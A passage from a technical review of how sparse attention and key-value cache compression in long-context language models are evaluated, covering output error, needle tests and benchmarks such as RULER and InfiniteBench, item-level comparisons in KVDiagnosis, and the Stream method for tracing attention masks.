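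The three selectors tested were MInference (Jiang et al.); SeerAttention, which learns to predict important blocks; and FlexPrefill, which adapts its pattern and budget to each text.

| Selector | Model family | $E$, original ranking | $E$, MASA ranking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MInference | Llama | 1.096 | 1.092 | 0.41% |
| SeerAttention | Llama | 0.00184 | 0.00181 | 2.10% |
| FlexPrefill | Llama | 0.0491 | 0.0479 | 2.34% |
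| FlexPrefill | Qwen | 0.0420 | 0.0390 | 7.17% |

All four reductions are small, but their 98.75% confidence intervals lie above zero. The test uses selected settings rather than independent held-out cases, so it may somewhat overstate the gains. The results support the idea that values carry useful information for selection, but not the stronger claim that ignoring values is the main flaw of existing selectors, because the baseline errors differ by a factor of almost 600 and changing the ranking rule barely changes them. Some of that spread may come from the models, since MInference and SeerAttention ran on different versions of Llama.

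MInference's $E$ of 1.096 means that, on average, its outputs were further from the dense outputs than zeros would have been. This is strange because its RULER scores in the same paper, though measured under different settings, match or exceed those of dense attention at most lengths. A single layer with an $E$ near 8 could produce this average even if the other seven were close to 0.1. The outputs could also point in the right direction but be about twice as long as they should be, as happens when a mask drops an attention sink. Per-layer scores and cosine similarities would distinguish these cases, but the paper gives only averages.

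Niu and colleagues also found modest gains when they ranked keys by their own value-aware score instead of by attention score. They ran Qwen3-8B on 30 LongBench texts of 8,000 tokens with a budget of 1,024 keys. The value-aware score left the mean squared error unchanged to two digits in layer 15 and reduced it by about 13% in layer 35. It reduced the error in the model's final scores for the next token from 0.337 to 0.313, or about 7%. Niu and colleagues don't divide these errors by the size of the dense output, so the figures can't be compared across layers or with MASA's.

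Reconstruction error also depends on which dense attention is used as the reference. *Jet-QSparse* stores most keys and values as 4-bit numbers, and its error formula compares sparse attention with dense attention over those same rounded numbers. The formula therefore excludes rounding error, so the output could differ from the original model's even if the measured error were zero.

### When random clusters do better

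Because the error is a product, a mask that drops a lot of weight can still have a small error if its kept and dropped values have similar means. Nordenram and Dittmann found signs of this in two models that read their input in both directions, the image model DINOv2 and TabPFN-3, which makes predictions from tables.

The method and its competitors group keys into clusters, then keep the clusters whose average key best matches the query. Assigning keys to clusters at random, while still selecting the best-matching clusters, sometimes gave better results than grouping similar keys. This is unexpected, because grouping similar keys puts the important ones together, so a small budget should cover more of the weight.

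Nordenram and Dittmann explain this with the second factor. When the keys with high attention weights also have unusual values, keeping only those keys moves the kept mean away from the dropped mean. A random cluster contains a mixture of tokens, so its mean value is closer to that of the whole input. Keeping a random cluster drops more attention mass, but in these models the smaller gap between the means can outweigh that.

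In the published comparison on TabPFN-3, which covered six large datasets, random clusters with 40% of the clusters kept preserved 96.9–99.9% of dense attention's accuracy. SVOO, which clusters similar tokens and was set to cover about 80% of the attention weight, preserved 91.8–99.7%. Random clusters did at least as well on every dataset, but the two methods had unequal budgets. On images, random clusters were a strong baseline when output quality was compared against running time, but that isn't a comparison at equal mask size either.

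The advantage disappears when a method represents each dropped cluster by its average key and value instead of omitting it. The remaining error depends on how much the weights and values vary within each dropped cluster, so tight clusters produce less error than random ones. ClusterAttention, which uses this approach, preserved at least 99.2% of dense accuracy on all six datasets while attending fully to a tenth of the clusters.

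Nobody has shown that random clusters beat high-mass ones in long-context language models, where attention is often more concentrated and a few tokens can hold the answer. The result still matters for interpreting output errors, because a mask with a low error may have found the important keys or only kept a representative sample.

### When value-aware ranking helps the answers

Zhang and colleagues tested their deletion cost on cache eviction, which permanently removes keys and values from memory before the model starts to answer. They started with SnapKV, which ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt, and replaced its ranking score with the deletion cost. They left everything else unchanged, including the budget. The test covered 16 LongBench tasks, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5% and 10%, for a total of 96 combinations.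 Each combination used 100 examples of at most 8,192 tokens.

On average, the new ranking raised scores by only 0.2 points. The effect depended on whether eviction had lowered the score. In the 62 combinations where the full cache beat SnapKV, the new ranking improved 72.6% of the scores, with a mean gain of 0.54 points. In the other 34, it improved 32.4% of the scores, and scores fell by 0.44 points on average.

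Part of this contrast is a statistical artefact. If SnapKV scores badly on a set of examples by chance, both the full cache and the new ranking will look better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked this by sorting the combinations on half of the examples and measuring the change on the other half. The gain shrank to 0.32 points and the loss to 0.20, and the confidence interval for the loss included zero. The gain therefore seems real but small, and the evidence that value-aware ranking does harm elsewhere is weaker.

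The effect also depended on the type of task. Where the full cache was better and the evidence didn't depend on several linked passages, scores rose by an average of 0.69 points. On tasks with strongly linked evidence, such as structured records, they fell by an average of 0.59 points. Ranking blocks one at a time can keep part of the evidence and delete the rest, even when each block's value is estimated more accurately.

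Removing the factor $1/(1-a)^2$, which accounts for renormalisation, made little difference. Over a larger set of 264 combinations, the versions with and without it gave the same result on whether the new ranking helped 90.5% of the time. This is plausible because the factor is close to 1 for any block with a small share of the weight. It matters for a block that contains a sink, but such a block usually ranks high anyway.

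### What a small error leaves open

Output error weights every direction of the head output equally, but later layers may depend on some directions more than others. In the six-key example, suppose later layers use only the second entry, which carries the needle's fact. The error in that entry is 100% for mask A and 22% for mask B. If later layers use only the first entry, A is better, with an error of 16% against 45% for B. The overall relative errors, 0.91 for A and 0.27 for B, match neither case.

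Measuring after the output matrix, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, excludes differences that never reach the running state, but it doesn't show how the remaining differences affect later layers. Wan and colleagues show that their score can also use a weighted error, calculated by multiplying the values by a matrix that emphasises chosen directions. The weights must be chosen separately, for example by using a direction known to affect the model's answer.

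Errors can also matter more at some positions than at others. Niu and colleagues applied sparse attention to one stretch of an 8,000-token text at a time and measured the change in the model's final scores. Making the first 2,000 queries sparse did more damage than making the last 2,000 sparse. They attribute this to the fact that every later token can attend to the early ones, so early errors spread through the following layers. An error averaged over queries in a single layer doesn't include this effect.

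For interpretability, the more serious problem is that a small error doesn't identify which links a head uses. Keys 5 and 6 in the example have the same weight and the same value, so the masks {1, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 6} produce identical outputs. The same can happen in a real text that repeats a name many times. The dense head draws on every mention, but two masks that each keep only a few, with no mentions in common, may both reproduce its output almost perfectly.

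Output error is even less informative if a method can also choose its own weights. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that some set of at most $d + 1$ keys can match the dense output exactly. Many different sets may do so, with weights that need not resemble the dense ones. An error of zero therefore shows that the chosen values can be combined into the right vector, but it isn't evidence that the head attends to those tokens.

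## Needle tests, long-context benchmarks and agreement with the dense model

A task score measures only the model's answers, unlike key recall, covered mass and output error. Most published comparisons report task scores because they measure what users care about, but two models can reach the same answer with very different attention patterns.

### How a needle test works

A needle test hides a fact in a long text and asks about it at the end. The basic version in *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) hides a sentence that gives a random "magic number" for a keyword among essays or repeated filler sentences. The final question names the keyword, and a program checks whether the model's output contains the number. If a prompt has several correct answers, the score is the share of them in the output, which is also a kind of recall, but over answers rather than attention keys.

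The needle test works at any length, and a model can't have learned a random number in training. We also know which tokens hold the answer, so we can use the same prompts to measure how much attention weight a mask keeps on the needle.

The basic version is easy because a sentence about magic numbers stands out in an essay, so a selector may keep it without matching it to the question. Hsieh and colleagues therefore added versions with several needles. In one, the model has to return the number for one keyword and ignore the others. In its hardest setting, distracting needles fill the whole text. Other versions ask for every number that belongs to a keyword, or for the numbers of several keywords at once.

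### What the benchmark suites add

RULER combines these needle tests with other synthetic tasks, 13 in total, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the model must follow a chain of variables in which X2 copies X1, X3 copies X2 and so on. In another, it must find the most frequent words in a long list, which is hard with a small budget because the evidence is spread over the whole text. Most of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the basic needle test, but only about half still did well on the full suite at 32,000 tokens, meaning they beat Llama-2-7B's score at 4,000.

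*∞Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces InfiniteBench, a benchmark of 12 tasks with an average length of about 200,000 tokens. Two of its retrieval tasks look similar but differ greatly in difficulty. In passkey retrieval, the prompt opens with an instruction to find a hidden passkey, and the text then states the five-digit key twice. In key-value retrieval, the text is a long list of paired random identifiers, and the model must return the partner of the identifier given in the question. Nothing distinguishes the right pair until the question appears. GPT-4 scored 100% on passkeys and 89% on key-value pairs, while a long-context version of Mistral scored 93% and 0%.

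LongBench has 21 datasets of more realistic material in English and Chinese. Its English documents average 6,711 words, according to *Stacked from One* (2026). That is roughly 9,000 tokens, so a budget of 2,048 keys covers almost a quarter of a typical document.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers seven kinds of task at up to 128,000 tokens, including answering with citations, ranking passages and learning from many examples. Yen, Gao and colleagues also tested how well synthetic tasks predict realistic ones. Across 35 models, no synthetic task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. Most models either passed the basic needle test perfectly or failed it almost completely, so its scores were of little use for ranking them. Needle tests with distractors were more informative, and question answering over retrieved passages was more informative still.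 These correlations compare different models rather than dense and sparse versions of one model, so they don't directly show which tasks detect a bad mask.

The scoring method also affects what a benchmark can detect. InfiniteBench scores summaries with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. When Yen and colleagues had models summarise novels from prompts of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.3 on ROUGE and GPT-4o scored 17.0. When the scoring was based on checking individual claims, they scored 15.3 and 32.9. Equal ROUGE scores for a dense and a sparse model are therefore poor evidence that their summaries are equally good.

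### Current models on two needles

Recent sparse-trained models do well on needle tests at lengths that earlier models couldn't process at all, but their scores still fall as texts grow. *LiteTopK* hides two facts in each text and counts an answer only if it contains both. These are the scores with each model's original selection program:

| Model | 64K–128K tokens | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
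|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.1% | 95.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% |
| Hy-4-Preview | 94.4% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 42.7% |

The four length ranges contain 50, 20, 10 and 5 test texts, each with the needles at many positions, so the scores in the last column are rough. The test is also harder than a single-needle test because the model must find both facts. A model that found each fact independently 79% of the time would find both about 62% of the time.

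All three models use sparse attention, and the test has no dense baseline, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from selection and how much would also occur with dense attention. The faster program picks the same keys as the original, yet their scores differ by up to 0.29 points. Scores also vary slightly between runs of the original program, so differences of this size aren't meaningful.

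### The task decides the verdict

The tables in the MASA paper are unusually useful because they list dense and sparse scores for the same model on each task. The table below gives Wan and colleagues' InfiniteBench results for Llama-3.1-8B with dense attention and with FlexPrefill.

| Task | Dense | FlexPrefill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval | 99.15 | 98.64 | −0.51 |
| Retrieving a number with repeated digits | 99.66 | 99.83 | +0.17 |
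| Key-value retrieval | 60.00 | 44.00 | −16.00 |
| Finding a number by rank in a list | 24.29 | 31.14 | +6.85 |
| Finding a bug in code | 16.75 | 16.75 | 0 |
| Filling in names in film scripts | 21.50 | 19.50 | −2.00 |
| Questions about English novels | 25.92 | 24.82 | −1.10 |
| Multiple choice about English novels | 69.43 | 69.43 | 0 |
| Questions in Chinese | 31.95 | 35.46 | +3.51 |
| Summaries of novels | 31.91 | 31.82 | −0.09 |
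| Average | 48.06 | 47.14 | −0.92 |

FlexPrefill has a net loss of 3 answers on the 590 passkey prompts and 80 on the 500 key-value prompts, so testing only passkeys would suggest that it loses almost nothing. In the average, gains on the number list and the Chinese questions offset nearly two thirds of the key-value loss.

Which of two selectors scores higher can also depend on the task. With MASA's ranking rule, the same system recovers most of the loss on key-value retrieval, scoring 54.4, but scores 98.31 on passkeys, slightly lower than with the original rule.

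Some of the zeros in the table are uninformative because the dense model can't do the task, so sparse attention can't lower the score much. The bug-finding task offers four options, and both versions score below the 25 expected from random guessing. Qwen2-7B scores zero on key-value retrieval with either kind of attention. HELMET has similar cases at 128,000 tokens, where dense Llama-3.1-8B scores 95.2 on synthetic retrieval but only 2.9 on answering with citations. The most informative tasks are those on which the dense model does well but not perfectly.

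Averaging over context lengths can also hide large losses at long lengths. On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, MInference averages 85.4 against 88.7 for dense attention, but at 128,000 tokens it scores 58.2 against 78.1. Wan and colleagues took the MInference figures from an earlier paper, whose settings may differ.

### Why a sparse model can score higher

Sparse attention can score higher than dense attention. In the matched comparison on a different version of Llama, MInference averages 87.0 on RULER and dense attention averages 84.4. MInference leads by 0.5 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.4 points at 128,000. In the previous section, MInference had by far the largest output error, though under different settings.

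A sparse mask may improve needle retrieval by removing distractions. Suppose a dense head puts 5% of its weight on the needle and 95% on irrelevant tokens. If a mask drops four fifths of the irrelevant weight and renormalises the rest, the needle's share rises to 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. This fourfold increase may well help the model answer correctly, but the mask keeps only 24% of the dense weight, so it approximates the dense head poorly.

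This explanation fits the larger gains in longer texts, which contain more irrelevant tokens, but the tables include no test of it. In related work, Xiu and colleagues found that exact top-k attention during answer generation could match or beat dense attention on HELMET and LongBench v2, a later and harder version of LongBench. They then fine-tuned a model with top-k attention that kept 1% of the keys. With top-k attention, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, and its attention became more concentrated. This shows that a model can adapt to a sparse mask, but not that the dropped keys were distracting the original model.

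Small gains can also come from tuning. MASA's ranking rule raises FlexPrefill's RULER average on Llama from 89.18 to 89.94. Wan and colleagues tried three limits on the length of the value vectors, got averages of 89.22, 89.26 and 89.94, and reported the best in their main table. The other two limits improve on FlexPrefill by less than 0.1 points.

### What a task score hides

A needle score can stay high even when most of the individual masks miss the needle, because it may be enough for one head to keep it. If each of eight heads independently keeps the needle with a probability of 25%, at least one keeps it 90% of the time. Real heads aren't independent, so the actual figure may differ.

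A model may also answer correctly from its training, without using the context. RULER's question-answering tasks use public datasets, and Hsieh and colleagues found that several models relied more on knowledge from training as the texts got longer. Zhang and colleagues replace the names of the main characters in InfiniteBench's novels for this reason. A simple check is to delete the passage that contains the answer, run the dense model again, and exclude any question it still answers correctly.

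Finally, a single score covers every head, so a needle score of 98% on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, doesn't show which of the model's 1,024 heads have good masks. One selector can also score higher than another while covering less of the dense weight, as SAS did.

### Counting changed answers

Comparing the two models item by item reveals much more than comparing averages. Run the dense and sparse versions on the same prompts, always taking the most likely next token so that sampling adds no noise, and sort the items into a two-by-two table:

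| | Sparse right | Sparse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dense right | $a$ | $b$ |
| Dense wrong | $c$ | $d$ |

$$\text{score change} = \frac{c - b}{a+b+c+d}, \qquad \text{loss rate} = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

Averages only show $c - b$, so 50 losses and 50 gains cancel out. For a claim about fidelity, gains also count as disagreements, because the sparse model answered differently from the dense one. The items in $d$ also need checking, since the two models may have given different wrong answers.

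*KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, prepared for a 2027 conference) is the largest study of this kind. It tested eight ways of compressing the stored keys and values of Qwen3-8B, at up to three strengths each. Six delete keys, which works like a sparse mask that no later query can undo. The other two, ThinK and a quantised cache, keep every token but store its key or value less fully. The 2,600 prompts came from RULER at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and from two question-answering datasets, Qasper and HotpotQA. In 12,520 of the 59,800 compressed runs, the model gave a wrong answer where it had been right without compression.

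At the lightest setting, four methods scored within 0.3 points of the dense model's 90.0, but they failed 0.8% to 2.0% of the questions it had answered correctly. In some cases, the score did not fall at all despite these losses. On Qasper, the dense model answered 59 of 200 questions correctly. Storing keys and values in 4 bits gave the same score but lost 3 of those 59 answers, so it must have gained about as much on other questions. On RULER at 8,000 tokens, ThinK's lightest setting raised the score from 97.1 to 97.7, although it failed 2.2% of the questions the dense model had answered correctly.

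Methods with similar scores can fail on different questions. SnapKV and TOVA, which both delete keys, averaged 84.8 and 85.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and strength, less than 39% of the questions that either method lost were lost by both.

Item-level records can also reveal experimental mistakes. Qiu and colleagues first included a ninth method, PyramidKV, but its outputs were identical to SnapKV's in all 7,800 pairs of runs. The average scores alone would have shown only a tie. Their test program had bypassed the step that distinguishes PyramidKV from SnapKV, so they excluded PyramidKV.

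### Comparing next-token probabilities

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. To measure this, give both models the same tokens and compare their probabilities for the next one. If $P_t$ and $\hat P_t$ are the dense and sparse distributions over the vocabulary at step $t$, the average divergence over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, \hat P_t)$$

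A related measure is the change in the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. An increase of 1 means the sparse model gives each token, on a geometric average, about 37% of the probability the dense model gives it.

Teacher forcing feeds both models the same fixed text, so each step can be compared without the effects of earlier differences. The text can be the reference answer, as in *KVDiagnosis*, or the dense model's answer. The dense model's answer seems better for testing fidelity, since the reference may be text that neither model would write.

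In free-running generation, each model continues from its own output, as it would in use, and small differences accumulate. If a sparse model picks the dense model's token 99% of the time at each step, a 100-token answer matches completely only 37% of the time, though a long answer can be worded differently and still be right. Teacher forcing, however, can miss a small change that flips one important token, so it makes sense to report both tests. In 405 of the failures in *KVDiagnosis* (3.2%), the answer was wrong even though the measured probabilities had barely changed and the evidence was still available.

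### Was the evidence kept, attended to and used?

A lost answer doesn't reveal where the sparse computation went wrong. Qiu and colleagues looked for the cause by marking the passages that support each answer. For every layer and group of heads with shared keys, they checked whether at least half of each passage's tokens survived, then averaged the results into a coverage score. They also compared the attention weight on the surviving evidence with the dense model's weight on it, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. Fixed rules then sorted the failures:

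| Pattern | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Coverage below 50% | 40.3% |
| Coverage of 50–90% | 22.9% |
| Coverage of at least 90%, answer much less likely | 0.2% |
| ThinK or quantised cache, answer much less likely | 17.0% |
| Evidence available, but with under half the dense attention weight | 0.8% |
| Evidence available, probabilities almost unchanged | 3.2% |
| Several patterns at once | 12.4% |
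| No pattern | 3.2% |

Missing evidence is the most common pattern, but it may not be the cause of every failure. Coverage is an average over layers and heads, so the model may still keep a low-coverage passage in the one head where it matters. Attention figures are available for only 56% of the failures, so the 0.8% probably understates how often the model kept the evidence but failed to attend to it.

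Qiu and colleagues compared failures with 4,936 compressed runs that stayed correct, to check that the measures detect damage rather than compression in general. They scored each measure by the chance that a random failure looks worse on it than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Loss of coverage scored 0.75, loss of attention to the evidence 0.82, and next-token divergence 0.87. The probability measures unsurprisingly did best, since a model that gives a wrong answer usually assigns less probability to the right one. Coverage and attention are further from the outcome, so their scores are more informative about the cause.

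Of the 104 failures in which the evidence was available but got little attention, 96 recurred when the team reran them. The team then added $\log 4$ to the attention scores of the evidence tokens, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by four. This corrected 28 of the 96 answers. The same boost to an equal number of other tokens corrected only 6, and boosting the evidence in runs that were already correct made 3 of 92 answers wrong. This intervention is the strongest evidence that lack of attention caused some of these failures, though the boost didn't correct most of them.

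### Storage, accessibility and use

In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) similarly distinguish between whether information remains in the cache, whether the model's attention can reach it, and whether the model uses it when answering. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on short synthetic texts about invented people and things, deleting between 10% and 90% of the stored keys and values.

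Their main measure is the global eviction ratio, which is the share of answer tokens that every head has lost:

$$\text{global eviction ratio} = \frac{\text{answer tokens that no head keeps}}{\text{all answer tokens}}$$

The global eviction ratio counts a token as kept even if it survives in only one head out of eight, when average coverage would be just 12.5%. It is therefore better suited than average coverage to detecting when redundancy between heads runs out. The rate of made-up answers correlated strongly with this ratio and rose sharply in all the models as deletion approached 90%. Before that, enough heads usually kept the answer tokens for the models to keep answering.

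The 90% threshold may not apply to long prompts. The longest texts have about 1,100 words, and the dataset with the shortest texts uses 32-word biographies, where deleting 90% leaves only a few tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens would still have 10,000 left.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors to test what information remained stored. The classifiers sometimes still worked when the models answered incorrectly, and sometimes got worse while the answers stayed correct. The researchers conclude that keeping information isn't the same as using it. But the classifiers only predicted the type of answer, such as a person or a place. A vector can reveal that the answer is a person without containing the name, so the classifiers' success is weak evidence that the vectors still contained the answer itself.

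The study also suggests that a model can fail when too many heads focus on the same token, which leaves it less able to switch to other evidence. This fits some failures in which the answer tokens were kept, but unlike *KVDiagnosis*, the study doesn't change the attention to see whether the answers recover.

On questions where the right response was sometimes "I don't know", showing Qwen-2.5-7B the questions before compression lowered its score from 78.9 to 52.0. The change in the prompt is a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, that compression favours tokens related to the questions, because the paper's table lists both scores as measured without compression. The dense and sparse runs therefore need to use exactly the same prompt.

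### From a score to a claim

A task score can support the claim that a model with all its masks in place answers about as well as the dense model on the tasks tested, at that length and budget. The number of items determines how small a loss the score can rule out. With 500 items and 90% accuracy, a single score has a standard error of 1.3 points. If only the dense model gets 2% of the items right and only the sparse model gets another 2% right, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.9 points, which is another reason to run both models on the same prompts.

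One can infer almost nothing about a single head from the same score. If accuracy falls when only that head is made sparse, this suggests that the dropped links mattered. If accuracy doesn't change, the mask may be good, the other heads may have made up for the loss, or the head may have no role in the task. Switching the head off completely is a quick way to check. If the model still answers just as well, that task can't distinguish a good mask for the head from a bad one.

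## Stream, a method that uses sparse masks to trace long contexts

Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to show which parts of a long text each attention head attends to. It gives every head its own sparse mask, then uses the whole model's output to test whether the masks keep enough links. The first version appeared in October 2025 and a revision in February 2026. Stream is a good case for asking what a mask needs to count as an explanation.

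### The search for key blocks

Stream groups tokens into blocks, often of 32 tokens, or roughly a sentence. For each block of queries, it looks for the $k$ key blocks with the strongest links:

1. Divide the text's key blocks into $k$ branches of equal length.
2. Split each branch in half, which gives $2k$ candidates.
3. Score each candidate by a single representative, the first block in it that the queries are allowed to see. The score is the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the representative.
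4. Keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining branch is a single block.

A text of 16,384 tokens has 512 blocks. With $k = 8$, the last query block's search starts with eight branches of 64 blocks and reaches single blocks after six rounds. Each round scores 16 representatives, so the search needs 96 block scores instead of 512. Doubling the length of the text adds one round.

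For $T$ tokens, total computation grows like $T \log T$, which is close to linear, provided $k$ stays the same. If a text twice as long needs twice as many blocks per query, computation grows quadratically again. In measurements by Rosser and colleagues, a straight line fitted memory use well (mean $R^2$ of 0.93), while a $T \log T$ curve fitted running time less closely (0.73).

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) developed this search in *HiP Attention* to make inference faster. Rosser and colleagues changed little except to make it follow the model's own attention mask, so it skips blocks the queries can't attend to.

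### How the search loses a key

The search never returns to a branch it has dropped. In the example, dropping a candidate in the first round removes 32 blocks, or 1,024 tokens, based on the score of one block.

Suppose that only one of the 512 blocks matters to the last queries, and that its neighbours look no different from the rest of the text. Until the search reaches a branch that begins with the important block, a neighbour represents it and has about an even chance of making the top half. In half of all positions, the block must pass five such rounds, which happens about 3% of the time. Averaged over all positions, the search keeps the block about 11% of the time, compared with 1.6% for eight blocks chosen at random. Scoring every block would always find it.

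The search usually works better on real attention. In *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring keys tend to have similar scores, and that the typical difference grows with the distance between them. They prove that if this pattern holds and each branch is represented by its middle token, the better-scoring of two branches is more likely to contain the top key.

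Stream uses the first block instead, as the 2024 version of HiP did, so the proof doesn't cover it. A key near the end of one branch is closer to the start of the next branch than to the start of its own, so a high score there can favour the wrong branch. The first block of the text represents its own branch in every round, so the search always scores it directly. This makes Stream very good at finding an attention sink at the start of a text, although the link to that sink is usually the least informative one in the mask.

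Lee and colleagues also report that the search becomes almost random in its last rounds, when the remaining candidates are so close together that their scores hardly differ. Keeping a range of 16 tokens around each selected block raised HiP's LongBench score from 92.4% to 97.5% of the dense score but made prompt processing about 70% slower, so they left it out. Stream stops at blocks of 32 tokens, which may avoid some of this randomness.

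The losses can be large in long texts. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B found a five-digit passkey in repeated filler when HiP kept about 1,000 keys per query.

| Text length in tokens | Dense attention | HiP only while answering | HiP throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 94.0% | 68.2% |
| 128,000 | 100% | 82.0% | 32.7% |

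Some of this decline may come from the budget, since 1,000 keys are a smaller share of a longer text. An oracle top-k run would show how much. Rosser and colleagues present their approach as suitable for a million tokens, but their case studies stop at 20,000, and HiP still did well on this test at that length.

A further experiment shows that a single run of the search misses useful links. In 2024, Lee and colleagues ran HiP several times on Llama-2-7B, randomly shifting the points where branches split, and kept every link that any run found. The combined mask had 26–49% more links. It also gave lower perplexity than an ordinary HiP mask with the same number of links, so the improvement didn't come from size alone. The same method would test Stream's stability with little compute. A link that disappears when the branches shift is weak evidence for any claim about what a head does.

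### The acceptance rule

Stream uses a binary search to find the smallest $k$ for which the masked model reproduces two consecutive tokens of the original output. For each $k$ it tries, it builds masks for all heads and runs the masked model. With 625 blocks, the search takes about ten runs.

Stream keeps the first three layers dense. Lee and colleagues recommended this because early layers spread their attention widely, and found that perplexity improved most when going from two dense layers to three. Rosser and colleagues repeated the test and kept the setting. The dense layers can move information between any two tokens, so some of a needle's content may already have moved to other token positions by the fourth layer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, three of the 28 layers hold more than a tenth of all links before pruning, so a claim that Stream prunes 97–99% of links can only apply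 to the masked layers.

Rosser and colleagues chose to require only two matching tokens after varying $k$ and finding that, once the model matches two, it typically goes on to produce the full original output. The rule is therefore a reasonable shortcut for checking whole-model behaviour, but it is a much weaker test of the masks themselves.

Checking whether the next two tokens stay the same tests all heads at once, so a bad mask in one head can pass if other heads compensate. It also tests the end of the text most directly. A trace of 10,000 tokens has 313 query blocks, and a mask can be wrong for many of the middle blocks without changing the next two tokens. Those tokens may also be easy to predict from the last few words, in which case a mask that keeps only a local window and the first tokens might pass too. Rosser and colleagues don't report that control or a random one.

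The rule also gives every head and query block the same $k$. A query block that needs only one key block still gets $k$ when enough are visible, and a head that does nothing useful gets as many as a head that retrieves the answer. A link's presence in an accepted mask is therefore not evidence that the model needs it.

### Reasoning traces

The first case study is a search for thought anchors, steps in a chain of reasoning that have an unusually large influence on what follows. Paul Bogdan and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and identified receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Rosser and colleagues tested whether Stream's masks show the same structure with less computation.

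The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems ten times, and ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time were kept. Its reasoning was then split into chunks of 32 tokens, and GPT-4o labeled each chunk by its role, such as planning, computation or self-checking.

To find receiver heads, they averaged each head's attention over tiles of 32 by 32 tokens and measured how much attention each block received from later text. They looked for heads with high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values are far from the rest. Sink heads, which put most of their weight on the first token, can also have high kurtosis, so this rule can select them unless it excludes the first block.

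On traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, the accepted masks dropped 97–99% of links. They took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory to store than the dense patterns. A factor of 1,024 comes from storing one entry per 32 × 32 tile, and the rest comes from dropping tiles. In plots, the blocks that stood out under dense attention also stood out in the masks.

Rosser and colleagues chose the heads from averages of dense attention, then applied Stream to them. The study therefore suggests that Stream can preserve the pattern of a known receiver head, but it doesn't show that one could find these heads without computing dense attention.

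The comparison with the dense pattern also mixes two measures. The dense plot shows the average attention in each tile, while Stream ranks a tile by its largest dot product. A tile with one strong link and 1,023 weak ones can rank high in Stream but look faint in the dense plot. The reverse can happen with a tile of many moderate links.

The most attended chunks were partly those that position alone would predict. In traces of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the chunks that set up the problem and those that stated the final answer consistently received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks at the start and to strong attention between neighbouring tokens near the end. Smaller peaks in attention fell on planning, uncertainty and self-checking in longer traces, and on computation in shorter ones. However, the selected heads changed with the length of the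 trace and became harder to identify as traces grew, so the differences between short and long traces may partly reflect different heads.

### Needles in Gemma 3

The second case study uses needle tests from RULER and Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Here a mask passes if the model retrieves two consecutive tokens from the needle, which may be only part of the answer. The masks dropped 90–96% of links at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The needle was still visible as a column in the head that Rosser and colleagues plotted, again chosen by its kurtosis.

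They then tried to trace the needle's route to the answer. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the needle near the middle, the model succeeded with $k = 6$ and failed with $k = 3$. They subtracted the smaller masks from the larger ones in every layer and head, then followed the remaining links from the needle to the output. The needle's information appeared to take two routes, one through blocks 18 and 19 and the other through the last few blocks of the text.

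This is the most ambitious use of Stream, and it comes closest to a causal claim, because retrieval depends on something that differs between the two sets of masks. But the two sets differ greatly. The text has 32 blocks, and keeping six per query block retains about a third of the block links available to the model, far more than the headline shares suggest. If each head picked six blocks at random for the last query block, it would include the needle's block 19% of the time, and at least one of 20 heads would do so 98% of the time, so some route from the needle to the output would almost certainly appear by chance.

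The smaller masks also may not be contained in the larger ones. A search with $k = 3$ starts from three long branches and a search with $k = 6$ starts from six shorter ones, so they can make different mistakes. Subtracting the smaller masks from the larger ones then mixes the links that a larger budget adds with links that the smaller search happened to miss. A direct check would be to add only the traced links to the $k = 3$ masks and see whether retrieval recovers.

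Rosser and colleagues also varied the position of the needle. Needles near the start remained easy to retrieve as texts grew, but pruning caused retrieval failures for needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. The paper's formula for the pruning level contradicts its description of which settings prune more, so the level at which these failures begin is uncertain.

The paper attributes this to the fixed $k$ and suggests letting it vary. Queries late in the text have more key blocks to choose from, so keeping the same number prunes more of their links. This can explain why longer texts are harder. It doesn't fully explain why late needles do worse than early ones, because the question comes at the end in both cases and its queries have the same number of blocks to choose from. Early needles may do better because more tokens come after them that can pass their content on to the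 answer.

### What the case studies leave unmeasured

Rosser and colleagues state that Stream "makes no causal claims" and covers only attention, not the rest of each layer. They also describe the two-token rule as a practical proxy. These limits are reasonable for a first version, but even the more modest claim that the masks show where the dense heads attend is based on comparing pictures.

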